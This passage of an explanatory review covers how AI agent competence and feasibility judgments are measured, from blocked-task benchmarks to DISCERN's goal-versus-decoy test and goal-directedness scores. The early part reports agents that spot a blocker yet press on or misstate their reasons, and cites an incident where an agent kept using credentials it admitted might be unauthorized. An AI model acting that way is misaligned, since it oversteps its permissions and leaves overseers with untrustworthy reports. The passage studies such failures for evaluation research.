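- **Trap:** the task looks normal until the agent reads a particular file or record.

They also kept the original tasks, which show how often the agent refuses work it could do. The impossible tasks from Cheng and colleagues could not measure this.

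To meet the strict standard on a blocked task, the agent had to identify the blocker, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason. GPT-5.5 identified the blocker in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks (84.4%) but met the whole standard in only 26 (40.6%).

In the other 28 cases, the agent noticed the problem but failed at least one of the remaining conditions. It didn't necessarily continue knowingly in all 28, because a run also failed if the agent stopped but gave the wrong reason or never filed the required notice. The researchers therefore don't treat the gap of 44 percentage points as a measure of how much recognition affects action. Outside tests, too, an agent's recognition of a problem doesn't always stop the activity. The researchers cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident in which an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials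 might be unauthorized, and the activity continued anyway.

The requirement that the agent itself abandon the task affected the score. The software around a model, called a harness, supplies its prompts and tools and controls when it stops. In one condition, the harness could write the notice of abandonment, and it did so correctly on 53 of the 64 tasks. Counting those notices would have produced a score of 82.8%, although the agent had written none of them.

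### Better beliefs without better behaviour

Chen and colleagues then used an automated search to improve the harness while leaving GPT-5.5 unchanged. One search rewarded only correct behaviour on blocked tasks, and another also rewarded completing feasible ones. In separate sessions, they asked the agent for the probability that each task was feasible. In the AUC of these probabilities, feasible tasks are the signal trials and blocked tasks are the noise trials.

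The measured quality of the agent's beliefs barely changed on new command-line tasks, where the AUC was already 0.890 with the original harness and was 0.880 with the harness selected for both goals. The selected harness had greatly improved behaviour on the tasks used in the search, raising the share of blocked tasks that met the strict standard from 53.1% to 76.6%.

The opposite happened in a simulated shop, where the agent handled orders and exchanges for customers. These results come from 32 new pairs of tasks:

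| Harness | AUC of stated beliefs | Blocked tasks meeting the strict standard | Feasible tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.631 | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Selected for blocked tasks only | 0.858 | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Selected for both | 0.825 | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 |

Selecting a harness for blocked tasks raised the AUC by more than 0.2, but the agent handled no more blocked tasks correctly and completed fewer than half as many feasible ones. The agent never formally refused a feasible task, so the lost completions were failed attempts. Someone choosing a harness by AUC alone would pick this one, which does the least useful work. The harness selected for both goals had a slightly lower AUC and completed twice as many tasks.

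Each task was run only once per harness, so the difference between 8 and 10 blocked tasks is weak evidence of a real difference. The fall from 19 to 9 is harder to attribute to chance. The agent stated its beliefs in a separate session, so they may not match what it believed while doing the task. Even an accurate rating doesn't change the agent's behavior if the agent never consults it.

The timing of the evidence may partly explain this. In the shop, none of the three harnesses handled any of the 11 new traps correctly, even on a looser standard that ignored the agent's reason. Traps were also the hardest kind of task used in the search. An agent that has already started has to notice the new evidence and then abandon its plan, which a question asked in a separate session doesn't test.

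In the shop, after one neutral request to reconsider, the agent with the harness selected for both goals corrected 58% of its wrong judgments about feasibility and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones. Among tasks it had correctly judged feasible, it wrongly gave up on 3.5%. A blanket shift towards saying "blocked" would have made that figure higher. The request may have worked partly by prompting the agent to gather more evidence.

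Giving up too soon is also a failure, even on a task that is blocked. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) requires a coding agent to make reasonable checks before it hands a task back to a person. In some of its tasks, the only faults are temporary, such as a command that fails once and then works, and the agent should retry. Without such tasks, an agent that stopped at the first error message could appear to know its limits.

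## Testing whether behaviour reveals the intended goal among decoys

An agent can also assess its own work without giving a confidence rating. After it receives a goal and acts, a separate part of the agent guesses the goal from the outcome, choosing between the true goal and several wrong alternatives, called decoys. The guess will be right more often than chance if the agent's behaviour depends on the goal in a way that shows in the outcome, but no more often than chance if the agent does the same thing whatever the goal.

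The test doesn't require anyone to check whether the task succeeded, so it is useful for training agents in environments that provide no reward. Signal detection theory can describe its scores because the test has the same form as a standard psychology experiment, but whether a right guess shows competence is a separate question.

### How DISCERN works

*Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) introduces DISCERN, a system that learns to control a video game or a simulated robot from images alone. The paper describes training as a game between two players, an imitator and a teacher. The imitator receives a goal image and can convey it to the teacher only by acting. The teacher sees the final image and guesses which of several candidate images the imitator received.

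The goals come from a buffer of 1,024 images the agent has already seen. At each step, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the current image replaces a random one in the buffer. As the agent improves, it reaches new places, and images of them enter the buffer and become goals. The researchers also tried a "diverse" buffer, which tends to keep images that differ from the rest.

At the start of each attempt, the system draws a goal at random from the buffer. A neural network called a goal-conditioned policy takes the goal and the current image and chooses actions for a fixed number of steps (50 in the games and 100 in the robot simulations).

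The teacher then compares the final image with each candidate. It converts every image into a list of 32 numbers, called an embedding, and measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. A similarity of 1 means that they point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles and −1 that they point in opposite directions. A softmax, which turns a set of scores into probabilities, gives the teacher's belief in the true goal:

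P(goal) = exp(βs) / [exp(βs) + exp(βs₁) + … + exp(βs_K)]

Here s is the final image's similarity to the goal, and s₁ to s_K are its similarities to K decoys drawn from the same buffer. A larger β makes the teacher favour the most similar candidate more strongly. DISCERN uses four decoys and a β of 5.

Suppose the final image has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 to the decoys. The teacher gives the goal a probability of 0.84. If the closest decoy had a similarity of 0.85 instead of 0.5, the probability would drop to 0.55. Training adjusts the embedding to raise this probability, which moves the final image closer to the goal and further from the decoys.

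The agent's reward, however, is its similarity to the goal, with negative values set to zero, so the reward would be 0.9 in both cases. The decoys shape the embedding that measures similarity, but once that embedding is in place, they don't affect the reward for a particular attempt. The researchers chose this reward because it stays between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on which decoys are drawn.

DISCERN also uses hindsight relabelling. In 25% of cases, it replaces the goal after the attempt with one of the last three images the agent saw, and sets the reward to 1. This gives the policy examples of success even when it rarely reaches its original goals. It also teaches the embedding to treat images that are close together in time as similar.

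A fair test uses only the original goals. Relabelled attempts aren't evidence of control, because the new goal matches the outcome by construction. If a quarter of the attempts were relabelled, a teacher choosing among five candidates could get all of those right, guess at chance on the rest, and score 40%. That is twice the chance level, even though the agent had no control.

### What DISCERN learned to control

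The researchers measured success separately from the teacher's guesses. In two Atari games, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, a goal counted as reached if the player's submarine or character ended up within 10% of the playable area, both horizontally and vertically, from its position in the goal image.

DISCERN reached a large share of the goals in both games. Agents trained with three alternative rewards, including one based on pixel differences, did not do so reliably, although they used the same policy design and relabelling. In Seaquest, DISCERN learned to match the position of the submarine and ignore the fish, which the agent can't directly control but which a pixel-based reward also counts.

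Both the learned reward and the relabelling seem necessary. With relabelling alone, the agent reached 12% of the goals in Seaquest and 11.4% in Montezuma's Revenge, about as many as an agent acting at random. With the learned reward alone, it reached 11.4% and 8%. The researchers call these results preliminary.

Tests on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical tasks, used 100 goals per task with 20 attempts at each. DISCERN did better than the alternatives on several tasks but not all. On a task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, it learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. On a task with a robot arm and gripper, no method reached more than a negligible share of the goals, though DISCERN learned to control several of the arm's individual dimensions.

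In DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment, the agent learned to roughly match the positions of the walls and horizon in the goal image, but it did not learn to reach the same location and viewpoint. These 2018 experiments show what this training signal could teach a small network trained from scratch, not what agents can do now.

### A forced choice with K + 1 alternatives

In a forced-choice experiment, a person has to pick out the one signal among several items. The teacher likewise has to pick out the intended goal among K + 1 candidates, K of which are decoys. With one decoy, the share of correct guesses equals the AUC, by Green's area theorem. More decoys make the test harder, and the equal-variance model predicts how much harder.

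Suppose the true goal evokes evidence of strength x. A decoy is weaker than that with probability Φ(x), so all K decoys are weaker with probability Φ(x)^K. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^K dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. As Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, explain, this is the chance that one draw from the signal distribution exceeds every draw from K independent noise distributions.

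The integral has no simple solution, but Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give an approximation that is accurate to about a quarter of a percentage point. It produces these scores:

| Alternatives | Chance | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 20% | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 59% | 87% |
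| 64 | 2% | 11% | 38% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 12% | 41% |

Each column holds ability constant and varies only the number of alternatives. A teacher with a d′ of 2 looks excellent with one decoy but is right on only 12% of trials with 999. DISCERN's training corresponds to the row with five alternatives. If the teacher had to choose from the whole buffer, the last row would be a closer match.

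A percentage is hard to interpret without the number of decoys. According to Hacker and Ratcliff's tables, a score of 70% requires a d′ of about 0.7 with two alternatives, 1.7 with five and 3.8 with 1,000. Converting scores to d′ lets us compare studies that used different numbers of decoys, as long as the model's assumptions roughly hold. They may not hold for a learned similarity, which can't go above 1 and needn't follow a bell curve. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* extends the calculation to signal and noise distributions with different spreads. In its example, accuracy falls from 74% with two alternatives to 64% with three and 58% with four.

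### How much information a right guess can prove

The teacher's probabilities also show how much the outcome reveals about the goal. The measure is mutual information, the same quantity that meta-I₂ᵣ uses to compare confidence with correctness. If every candidate set contains the true goal and K decoys drawn at random, then

information in bits ≥ log₂(K + 1) − average loss

The loss on each trial is −log₂ of the probability that the teacher gave to the true goal. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced this bound with a derivation that relied on an approximation, and *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof without one. In that paper, K is the number of all alternatives and the limit is log K, while in *Rethinking InfoNCE* (2021), K is the number of decoys only and the limit is log(K + 1).

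The loss can't be negative, so the result can't exceed log₂(K + 1). If a teacher always identifies the goal among 16 alternatives with complete certainty, the result is 4 bits, equivalent to the answers to four yes/no questions. The outcome may contain more information, but a test with 16 alternatives can't detect it.

A lower probability on the true goal can be better evidence when there are more candidates. A teacher that always gives the true goal a probability of 0.8 among five candidates certifies 2.3 − 0.3 = 2 bits, while one that always gives it 0.5 among 16 certifies 4 − 1 = 3 bits.

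For DISCERN, the limit is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, whereas picking out one of 1,024 equally likely goals takes 10 bits. Suppose those goals form 64 groups of 16, and an agent always reaches the right group but never aims for a particular goal within it. The agent conveys only 6 of the 10 bits, but with four random decoys the teacher would still be right about 97% of the time, because a decoy rarely comes from the same group as the intended goal.

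*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the true information is likely to exceed the limit when the data are images. Researchers who train image models this way therefore use large batches or keep past examples as decoys. Adding decoys to a test usually takes less work, because the agent doesn't have to act again and the teacher only has to compare the same outcome with more candidates.

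### Rewarding skills for being distinguishable

DISCERN adapted its objective from Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. Instead of a goal image, their agent receives an arbitrary label, which they call an option. The label means nothing at first. The agent acts, and a discriminator, which plays the same part as DISCERN's teacher, guesses the label from the final state. The reward is

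log q(option | start, end) − log p(option)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true label and p is how often the agent receives that label. With 30 equally common options, a certain and correct guess earns log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, while a guess at chance earns nothing. All 29 other options serve as decoys on every trial.

If two labels lead to the same place, the discriminator can't tell them apart, so the agent gets more reward by giving each label its own destination. In a grid world where random pushes disturbed 20% of steps, the 30 options ended up leading to different, well-defined places.

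Gregor and colleagues found that the method failed when they replaced its simple linear function with neural networks, unless they trained the policy with the reward fixed, then the reward with the policy fixed. They also found that it discouraged exploration, because the discriminator has not learned to recognize new places and so gives the agent a low reward for visiting them. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes the same penalty. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out that setting the number of options in advance limits how many the agent can learn.

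A second version of the method had no preset options and inferred the agent's individual actions from the final observation. Gregor and colleagues tested it on images of two handwritten digits, either of which the agent could raise or lower. The method estimated that the agent had learned to reach 99.5 of the 100 possible pairs, even though the handwriting varied at random. An information score can therefore closely match the true extent of an agent's control when the score isn't limited by a small set of decoys.

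*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) changed the original method in three ways. The discriminator guesses the label, which the paper calls a skill, from every state the agent visits instead of only the last. The agent receives all skills equally often throughout training. It also earns a bonus for acting as randomly as it can while keeping the skill recognizable.

Giving each skill an equal share of practice stops the agent from settling on a few. An agent that learns which skills to practise favours those that are already distinctive, so the others get no chance to improve. On a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, Variational Intrinsic Control soon used only a handful of skills. With equal shares, the same runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over, without a task reward.

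The bonus for randomness deals with a different weakness. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that two skills can be distinguished by a slight difference between states, even if nobody would call the skills different. An agent could stand still in 20 slightly different postures and earn the full reward. Random movement would blur such small differences, so the skills have to reach states that are further apart to stay recognizable.

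Eysenbach and colleagues also used the discriminator to imitate recordings of an expert's movements. They used it to identify the skill most likely to have produced each recording, then ran that skill. This reproduced standing upright, flipping and falling on the face, but not a handstand.

Practising every skill equally wastes practice on skills that are not improving. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, instead choose skills by how much practising them helps the discriminator. The discriminator's error for the skill in use is 1 minus the probability it gave that skill, and its error for any other skill is the probability it gave that other skill. Diversity Progress is the average fall in these errors across all skills. If practising one skill lowers the average error from 0.10 to 0.07 and practising another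 lowers it from 0.10 to 0.09, the agent will choose the first more often.

With 20 skills in three simulated environments, the choice of skills did not collapse as it had in Variational Intrinsic Control. On the half-cheetah, the skills also became distinguishable sooner than with equal shares, but the evidence for this faster learning is weak because it comes from looking at how well the skills separated in a plot after 100 rounds of training. Lintunen and colleagues say they lack a good measure of diversity. Reporting the discriminator's accuracy over time would at least have shown how quickly the skills became distinguishable.

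DISCERN has been grouped with methods that maximize the information between a goal and the behaviour it produces. Later methods in this group include *Fast task inference with variational intrinsic successor features* (2020) and *Relative variational intrinsic control* (2021), which both share authors with DISCERN, and contrastive intrinsic control (2022).

### How the choice of decoys changes the test

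Suppose a goal is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and an agent always goes to the right room but stops at a random spot. Its final position carries exactly 1 bit about the goal. The teacher sees the goal among 15 decoys and spreads its guess evenly over the candidates in the room that the agent reached. Its score depends on where the decoys come from:

| Source of the decoys | Right guesses | Apparent information |
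| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the other room | 100% | 4 bits |
| Either room at random | 12.5% | 0.95 bits |
| Always the same room | 6% | 0 bits |

The agent behaves identically in every row. Decoys from the other room make its behaviour look four times as informative as it is, and decoys from the same room hide its only ability. Drawing decoys at random, independently of the goal, guarantees that the apparent information doesn't exceed the true amount on average.

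Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, prove that when decoys are not independent, the estimate is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true information. In their simulation, it exceeded the true information. They note that researchers often use decoys that are not independent. One team training a model on speech, for example, got better results with decoys from the same speaker than with decoys from a mix of speakers.

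Breaking the rule can be reasonable if the aim is to train a model or test a particular ability rather than estimate information. Random decoys test whether the outcome is broadly right, while similar decoys test the details. In Seaquest, images with the same fish but a different submarine position would test whether the agent can steer. Images with the same submarine position but different fish would test something the agent can't directly control, so a poor score on them would be little evidence about its steering.

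Even one decoy that resembles the goal can greatly reduce accuracy. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* generalizes the forced-choice formula by giving each wrong alternative its own distribution. A teacher with a d′ of 2 and four random decoys is right 79% of the time. If one of those decoys is similar enough to the goal that its average evidence is 1.5 instead of 0, the score falls to 59%. Adding 11 random decoys to the original four would have the same effect.

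A compromise is to draw similar decoys in a controlled way. *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) shows that the information bound still holds when decoys come from a restricted class of distributions concentrated on part of the usual population. This makes the estimate less variable but more biased.

Adversarial decoys are those most likely to fool the teacher. *InfoNCE* (2024) describes several adversarial training methods, including one that makes the true match less similar and the decoys more similar. A decoy altered this way may not correspond to any state the agent could reach, so it seems safer to choose decoys from real goals when testing an agent.

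If the single decoy is the most confusing real goal, chosen after seeing the outcome, the test is as hard as one with every candidate present, because the teacher is right only if they rate the true goal above all the others. With a d′ of 2, a teacher would be right 92% of the time against one random decoy, but only 12% of the time against the most confusing of 999. The chance level would also fall, from 50% to 0.1%, so 12% would be well above chance.

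## Whether telling a goal from decoys shows competence

If a teacher picks out the intended goal more often than chance, the outcome must contain information about the goal. When the experimenter draws the goal at random and tells only the agent, that information can only come from the agent's actions. The agent must have acted differently for different goals, in ways that changed the outcome.

If no outcome can satisfy more than one candidate goal, the test also gives an upper bound on the agent's success rate. A teacher that guesses whichever goal the outcome satisfies will be right every time the agent succeeds. The best possible teacher must do at least as well, so if it is right on only 30% of trials, the agent succeeds on at most 30%. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the agent ever succeeds.

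### The agent that always goes to the next room

Suppose an experimenter sends an agent to room A, B, C or D, and the agent always goes to the next room instead, with A following D. The teacher sees only where the agent ends up. After enough trials, the teacher learns that an agent in room B was sent to A, and can then guess the goal correctly every time, even though the agent never reaches the right room.

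| Agent | Reaches the right room | Right guesses by the best teacher | Information about the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always goes to the next room | 0% | 100% | 2 bits |
| Usually goes to the right room, otherwise to a random other one | 70% | 70% | 0.64 bits |
| Picks a room at random | 25% | 25% | 0 bits |

The test gives its highest score to the agent that never succeeds. That agent can still reach all four rooms, and a user who knew the pattern could get it to room A by asking for D. This is like correcting a badly calibrated agent by reading a stated 45% as 90%. But the user would have to know which outcome each goal calls for, and the test was attractive because nobody had to check that.

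Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) state in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that the mutual information between goals and outcomes stays the same under any invertible transformation of the outcomes, meaning one that never merges two different outcomes. Moving every outcome one room along is such a transformation, so any objective that rewards only this information gives the room-shifting agent the maximum score.

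This is a problem when a goal describes a state that the agent is supposed to reach, as a goal image does in DISCERN. It is not a problem in Variational Intrinsic Control or *Diversity is All You Need*, where the labels mean nothing until the agent attaches a behaviour to them. If skill 3 leads to room B, then room B is the correct outcome for skill 3.

### How DISCERN discourages a mismatch

If DISCERN's teacher could learn any rule, it would give the room-shifting agent a perfect score, but two features of the design make this difficult.

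The first is that the teacher uses the same embedding for the final image and the candidate goals. Two images of room B have a similarity close to 1, the highest possible value. If the agent was sent to A but arrived in B, and one of the decoys shows B, the teacher can't rate A as clearly more similar to the final image than the decoy, so it can give A a probability of about 50% at most. With four equally common rooms, at least one of DISCERN's four decoys shows the room the agent reached on 68% of trials.

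This protection weakens as the number of rooms grows. In a ring of 64 rooms, a decoy would show the reached room on only 6% of trials. The embedding could then place neighbouring rooms close together, and an agent that always stopped one room away would earn almost the full reward.

The second feature is hindsight relabelling. When an agent sent to A arrives in B, relabelling changes the goal to B and assigns the highest possible reward, which directly trains the policy to reach B when B is the goal.

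The real evidence of DISCERN's competence is Warde-Farley and colleagues' separate check of the submarine's final position. Where such a check isn't possible, a teacher trained on a different agent's successful attempts would be a partial safeguard. This teacher would guess B whenever the agent was in B, so it would be wrong about the room-shifting agent every time.

### What else the score leaves out

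Even an agent that aims for the right outcome can get a misleading score. Random decoys make an agent with only rough control look precise, as in the example with 64 groups of goals. Trivial differences can also raise the score, as with the agent standing still in 20 slightly different postures. To discourage this, *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) adds noise to the predictor's input. A robot arm then gains little by lifting 9 cm for one skill and 10 cm for another, because only larger differences help the predictor.

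The teacher can tell skills apart only by differences it can observe, a point that *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) makes about robot movements. It can distinguish the two lifts if it sees the height of the arm, but not if it sees only which object moved. The highest possible reward is also the same whether the skills are useful or trivial.

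Goals with overlapping outcomes cause the opposite error. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this kind of reward requires each state to correspond to a single skill. Suppose the two possible goals are "go to the kitchen" and "go somewhere on the ground floor", where the kitchen is. An agent that goes to the kitchen for either goal always succeeds, but the teacher can only guess which goal it was given. The agent could raise its score by choosing a different room for the second goal, but this would be no more useful. Likewise, a coding agent might write the same good patch whether it was asked to fix one bug or to make all the tests pass.

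The score also omits three things that most people would count as part of competence:

- **Speed.** DISCERN's attempts have a fixed length, and the reward comes only at the end. Warde-Farley and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has no reason to finish early. In the Atari games, reaching the goal at step 5 earned no more than reaching it at step 50.
- **Reliability.** Suppose one agent reaches each of four rooms 75% of the time, while another always reaches A, B and C but goes to C when sent to D. The best teacher is right 75% of the time for both, but the second agent is useless to someone who needs it in D.
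- **Range.** DISCERN draws its goals from images the agent has already seen, so an agent that has never left one room would face goals only from that room.

In a simulation by Park and colleagues with a robot arm and a movable object, an agent trained with *Diversity is All You Need* learned to move the gripper in various ways and ignored the object. Moving the gripper was enough to make the skills distinguishable, so the agent had no reason to learn anything harder. A method that rewards long distances in the state space had the same result. Park and colleagues' own method instead gives more reward for changes that the agent's current skills rarely produce, and with it the agent learned to push the object in different directions.

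### Which kind of competence does the test capture?

Psychologists have also had trouble saying what competence is. Self-determination theory, a widely used account of human motivation, holds that people have a basic need to feel competent. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, take four facets of that need from earlier work and match each one to learning algorithms. The facets describe what people notice about their own actions, but they can be adapted into questions about an agent:

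| Facet | What the person notices | Question about an agent | Room-shifting agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effectance | Their actions have consequences, intended or not | Do its actions change the outcome? | Yes |
| Skill use | They have a chance to use a skill, or are using one | Can we tell which skill it is using? | Yes |
| Task performance | They are doing well at an intended task | Does it reach the goal? | No |
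| Capacity growth | Their skills are getting stronger or wider | Does it reach more goals than before? | No |

Identifying a goal from the outcome best fits the facet of competence called skill use. Lintunen and colleagues match *Diversity is All You Need* to this facet because its reward is highest when the agent can infer perfectly which skill it is using. They also place Variational Intrinsic Control there because it learns which skills suit which starting situation. The test also requires effectance, because the outcome could not reveal the goal of an agent whose actions changed nothing.

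Some systems measure task performance by how close the agent gets to its goal. Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals, for example, rewards an agent for reducing the distance, in a learned space, between its current state and the goal. DISCERN's reward is also a learned similarity to the goal, so it is closer to a measure of task performance than the teacher's guesses are.

Showing that an agent's capacity has grown requires comparing it with its earlier self. The teacher's share of right guesses can rise even if the agent hasn't improved, because the teacher is also learning and may have become better at reading the same behaviour. A fairer comparison would use one fixed teacher and the same decoys to score saved outcomes from early and late in training.

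Skill use may not be a separate part of competence. *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling* (Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, lists only effectance, task performance and capacity growth. The researchers also argue that these facets need not occur together. For instance, people who play very difficult video games report that they are learning even as they fail repeatedly. A test that captures one facet is therefore weak evidence about the others.

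### A formula linking discrimination to competence

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive a direct link between competence and the AUC for one setting, in which a language model judges other models' answers without an answer key. They assume that the model can only work out its own answer and check whether it matches the one being judged. How well the model separates right answers from wrong ones then depends on how often it can solve the problem itself.

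Suppose each problem has k possible answers, one of them right. The derivation makes three assumptions:

1. The judge reaches its own answer independently of the answer it is judging, and is right with probability c.
2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
3. The judge accepts an answer if it matches its own and rejects it otherwise.

Right answers are the signal trials. The judge accepts a right answer whenever it has solved the problem, so the hit rate is c. To accept a wrong answer, the judge must be wrong itself, which has probability 1 − c, and must also have chosen that particular wrong answer, which has probability 1/(k − 1). This gives

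H = c

F = (1 − c)/(k − 1)

With only two ratings, "accept" and "reject", the ROC curve has a single point between its corners. The area under the two straight lines that meet there is ½(1 + H − F). Putting in the two rates gives

AUC = ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

A judge that solves 62.6% of four-option problems (c = 0.626, k = 4) has an AUC of 0.5 + (ck − 1)/6, or 0.75. A judge that solves a quarter of them has an AUC of 0.5, because it does no better than guessing. As the number of possible answers grows, the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, since two wrong answers rarely match by chance.

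The AUC is lower if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Suppose the judge is wrong on 37.4% of problems and, whenever it is wrong, makes the same mistake as the model. F then rises from 0.12 to 0.374, and the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.63. Random noise in the judge's scores also pulls the AUC towards 0.5. The researchers therefore treat the formula as an upper limit. But a judge can exceed this limit if it can check an answer without solving the problem, for example by noticing that the units are wrong. They therefore restrict the claim to problems with a single answer and no marking guide or outside evidence.

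### How well the formula did in tests

The researchers tested the limit using answers that Claude Haiku gave while a program tried to improve Haiku's written instructions. They recorded the judge's scores but did not let them affect the program. To measure c, they had the judge attempt the problems itself and counted unfinished attempts as wrong.

| Task | Judge | c | Predicted limit | Measured AUC |
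| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research maths (k = 5) | Claude Sonnet | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions (free text) | Claude Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions (free text) | Claude Haiku | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Graduate science (k = 4) | Claude Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science (k = 4) | Claude Haiku | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The first three AUCs are within-task, meaning they compare right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. Comparing answers across all the factual questions gave Sonnet an AUC of 0.86, well above the predicted limit. Comparing only answers to the same question lowered it to 0.74. The higher figure included credit for telling easy questions from hard ones, which a judge can do without reading the answer.

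The science questions had only one answer each, so the researchers couldn't make this correction. That may explain why Haiku exceeded the limit there. Another possible reason is that seeing a worked answer helps a judge solve the problem, in which case its solo attempts would underestimate c.

These are weak tests of the formula. A judge that guesses at random stays within the upper limit as long as c is at least 1/k, and the researchers say that results above the limit would not refute the theory. They also tried four judges from other model families on the same three tasks. By my calculation from the formula, four of the twelve AUCs are above the limit. All twelve compare answers across questions, so differences in question difficulty may have inflated them.

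The evidence better supports the weaker claim that a judge needs some competence. On research maths, the four additional judges solved 8% to 21% of the problems and had AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, they solved 33% to 80% and had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. Competence wasn't always enough, though. One judge solved 42% of the science questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but had an AUC of 0.47.

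The predicted limit also depends on how researchers measure c. Sonnet solved 84% of the science questions if unfinished attempts are left out, and 62.6% if they count as wrong. Using the higher figure would raise its predicted limit from 0.75 to 0.89.

In a small follow-up, judges decided which changes to the instructions to keep. On factual questions, a judge whose AUC was clearly above chance never accepted a harmful change, but it rejected 44% of the helpful ones. The final instructions scored 0.825, compared with 0.875 when the decisions were random. With only three runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that a good AUC led to a better result.

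### Does the formula apply to goals?

The formula can describe a simple version of the goal test, in which the teacher sees one candidate at a time, either the true goal or a random decoy, and says "yes" only if the outcome matches the candidate. If the agent reaches its goal with probability c, then H is c. A random decoy matches the outcome with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1), so F and the AUC are the same as before. The room-shifting agent has a c of 0, which gives an AUC of 0.33 with four rooms, below chance as it should be.

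But this works only because the teacher's rule is fixed. A teacher that learns the pattern will have an AUC of 1 for the same agent. Solving the formula for c would then give a success rate of 100% for an agent that never succeeds. If we already know which outcome matches each goal, we can count the successes without the formula.

The original result, in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, also concerns the judge's competence, c, rather than the agent's. The claim is that a judge can't recognize a right answer much better than it can produce one. A teacher may be able to recognize a goal that it could never reach, just as a person can recognize a mountaintop in a photograph without being able to climb it. So the formula doesn't imply that a teacher's success in guessing goals measures the agent's competence.

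### Measuring how well an agent uses its abilities

Another approach is to measure how strongly the agent's behaviour is directed at a stated goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure this by how well the goal predicts the agent's actions. They model agents that pursue the goal with different degrees of success but otherwise act as randomly as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these models predicts the agent's actions than a model that gives every action the same probability.

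Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. Its score is 0.28 bits per move, or 0.19 in the natural-logarithm units the researchers use. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit. If the mouse's choices have no effect on whether the goal is met, the score is zero.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark agents that do worse than chance. The room-shifting agent scores 0.42 bits out of a possible 2 for "be in the named room", and this change would make that score negative. It scores the full 2 bits for "be in the room after the named one". The measure can separate these two goals because the researcher has to state what each one requires.

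Telling a goal from decoys still doesn't measure competence. In a simulated grid, agents that behaved perfectly scored lower as the target area grew from one square to four, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask instead how much of its ability an agent uses. Their measure is

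goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random. The score resembles the ratio meta-d′/d′, which compares an observer's confidence ratings with the best ratings its evidence allows. The room-shifting agent can reach any room but never reaches the right one, so it scores (0 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or −0.33.

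The researchers estimated what language models could do by testing them separately on parts of a task. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. Most models then built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but its towers were still worse than its measuring ability allowed.

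An agent can score high without being very capable. On a task that involved planning and building two towers of similar height, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to 1. The measure is also accurate only if a model tries its hardest on the small tasks. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate how fully it uses them. These models date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the method could be applied to newer ones.

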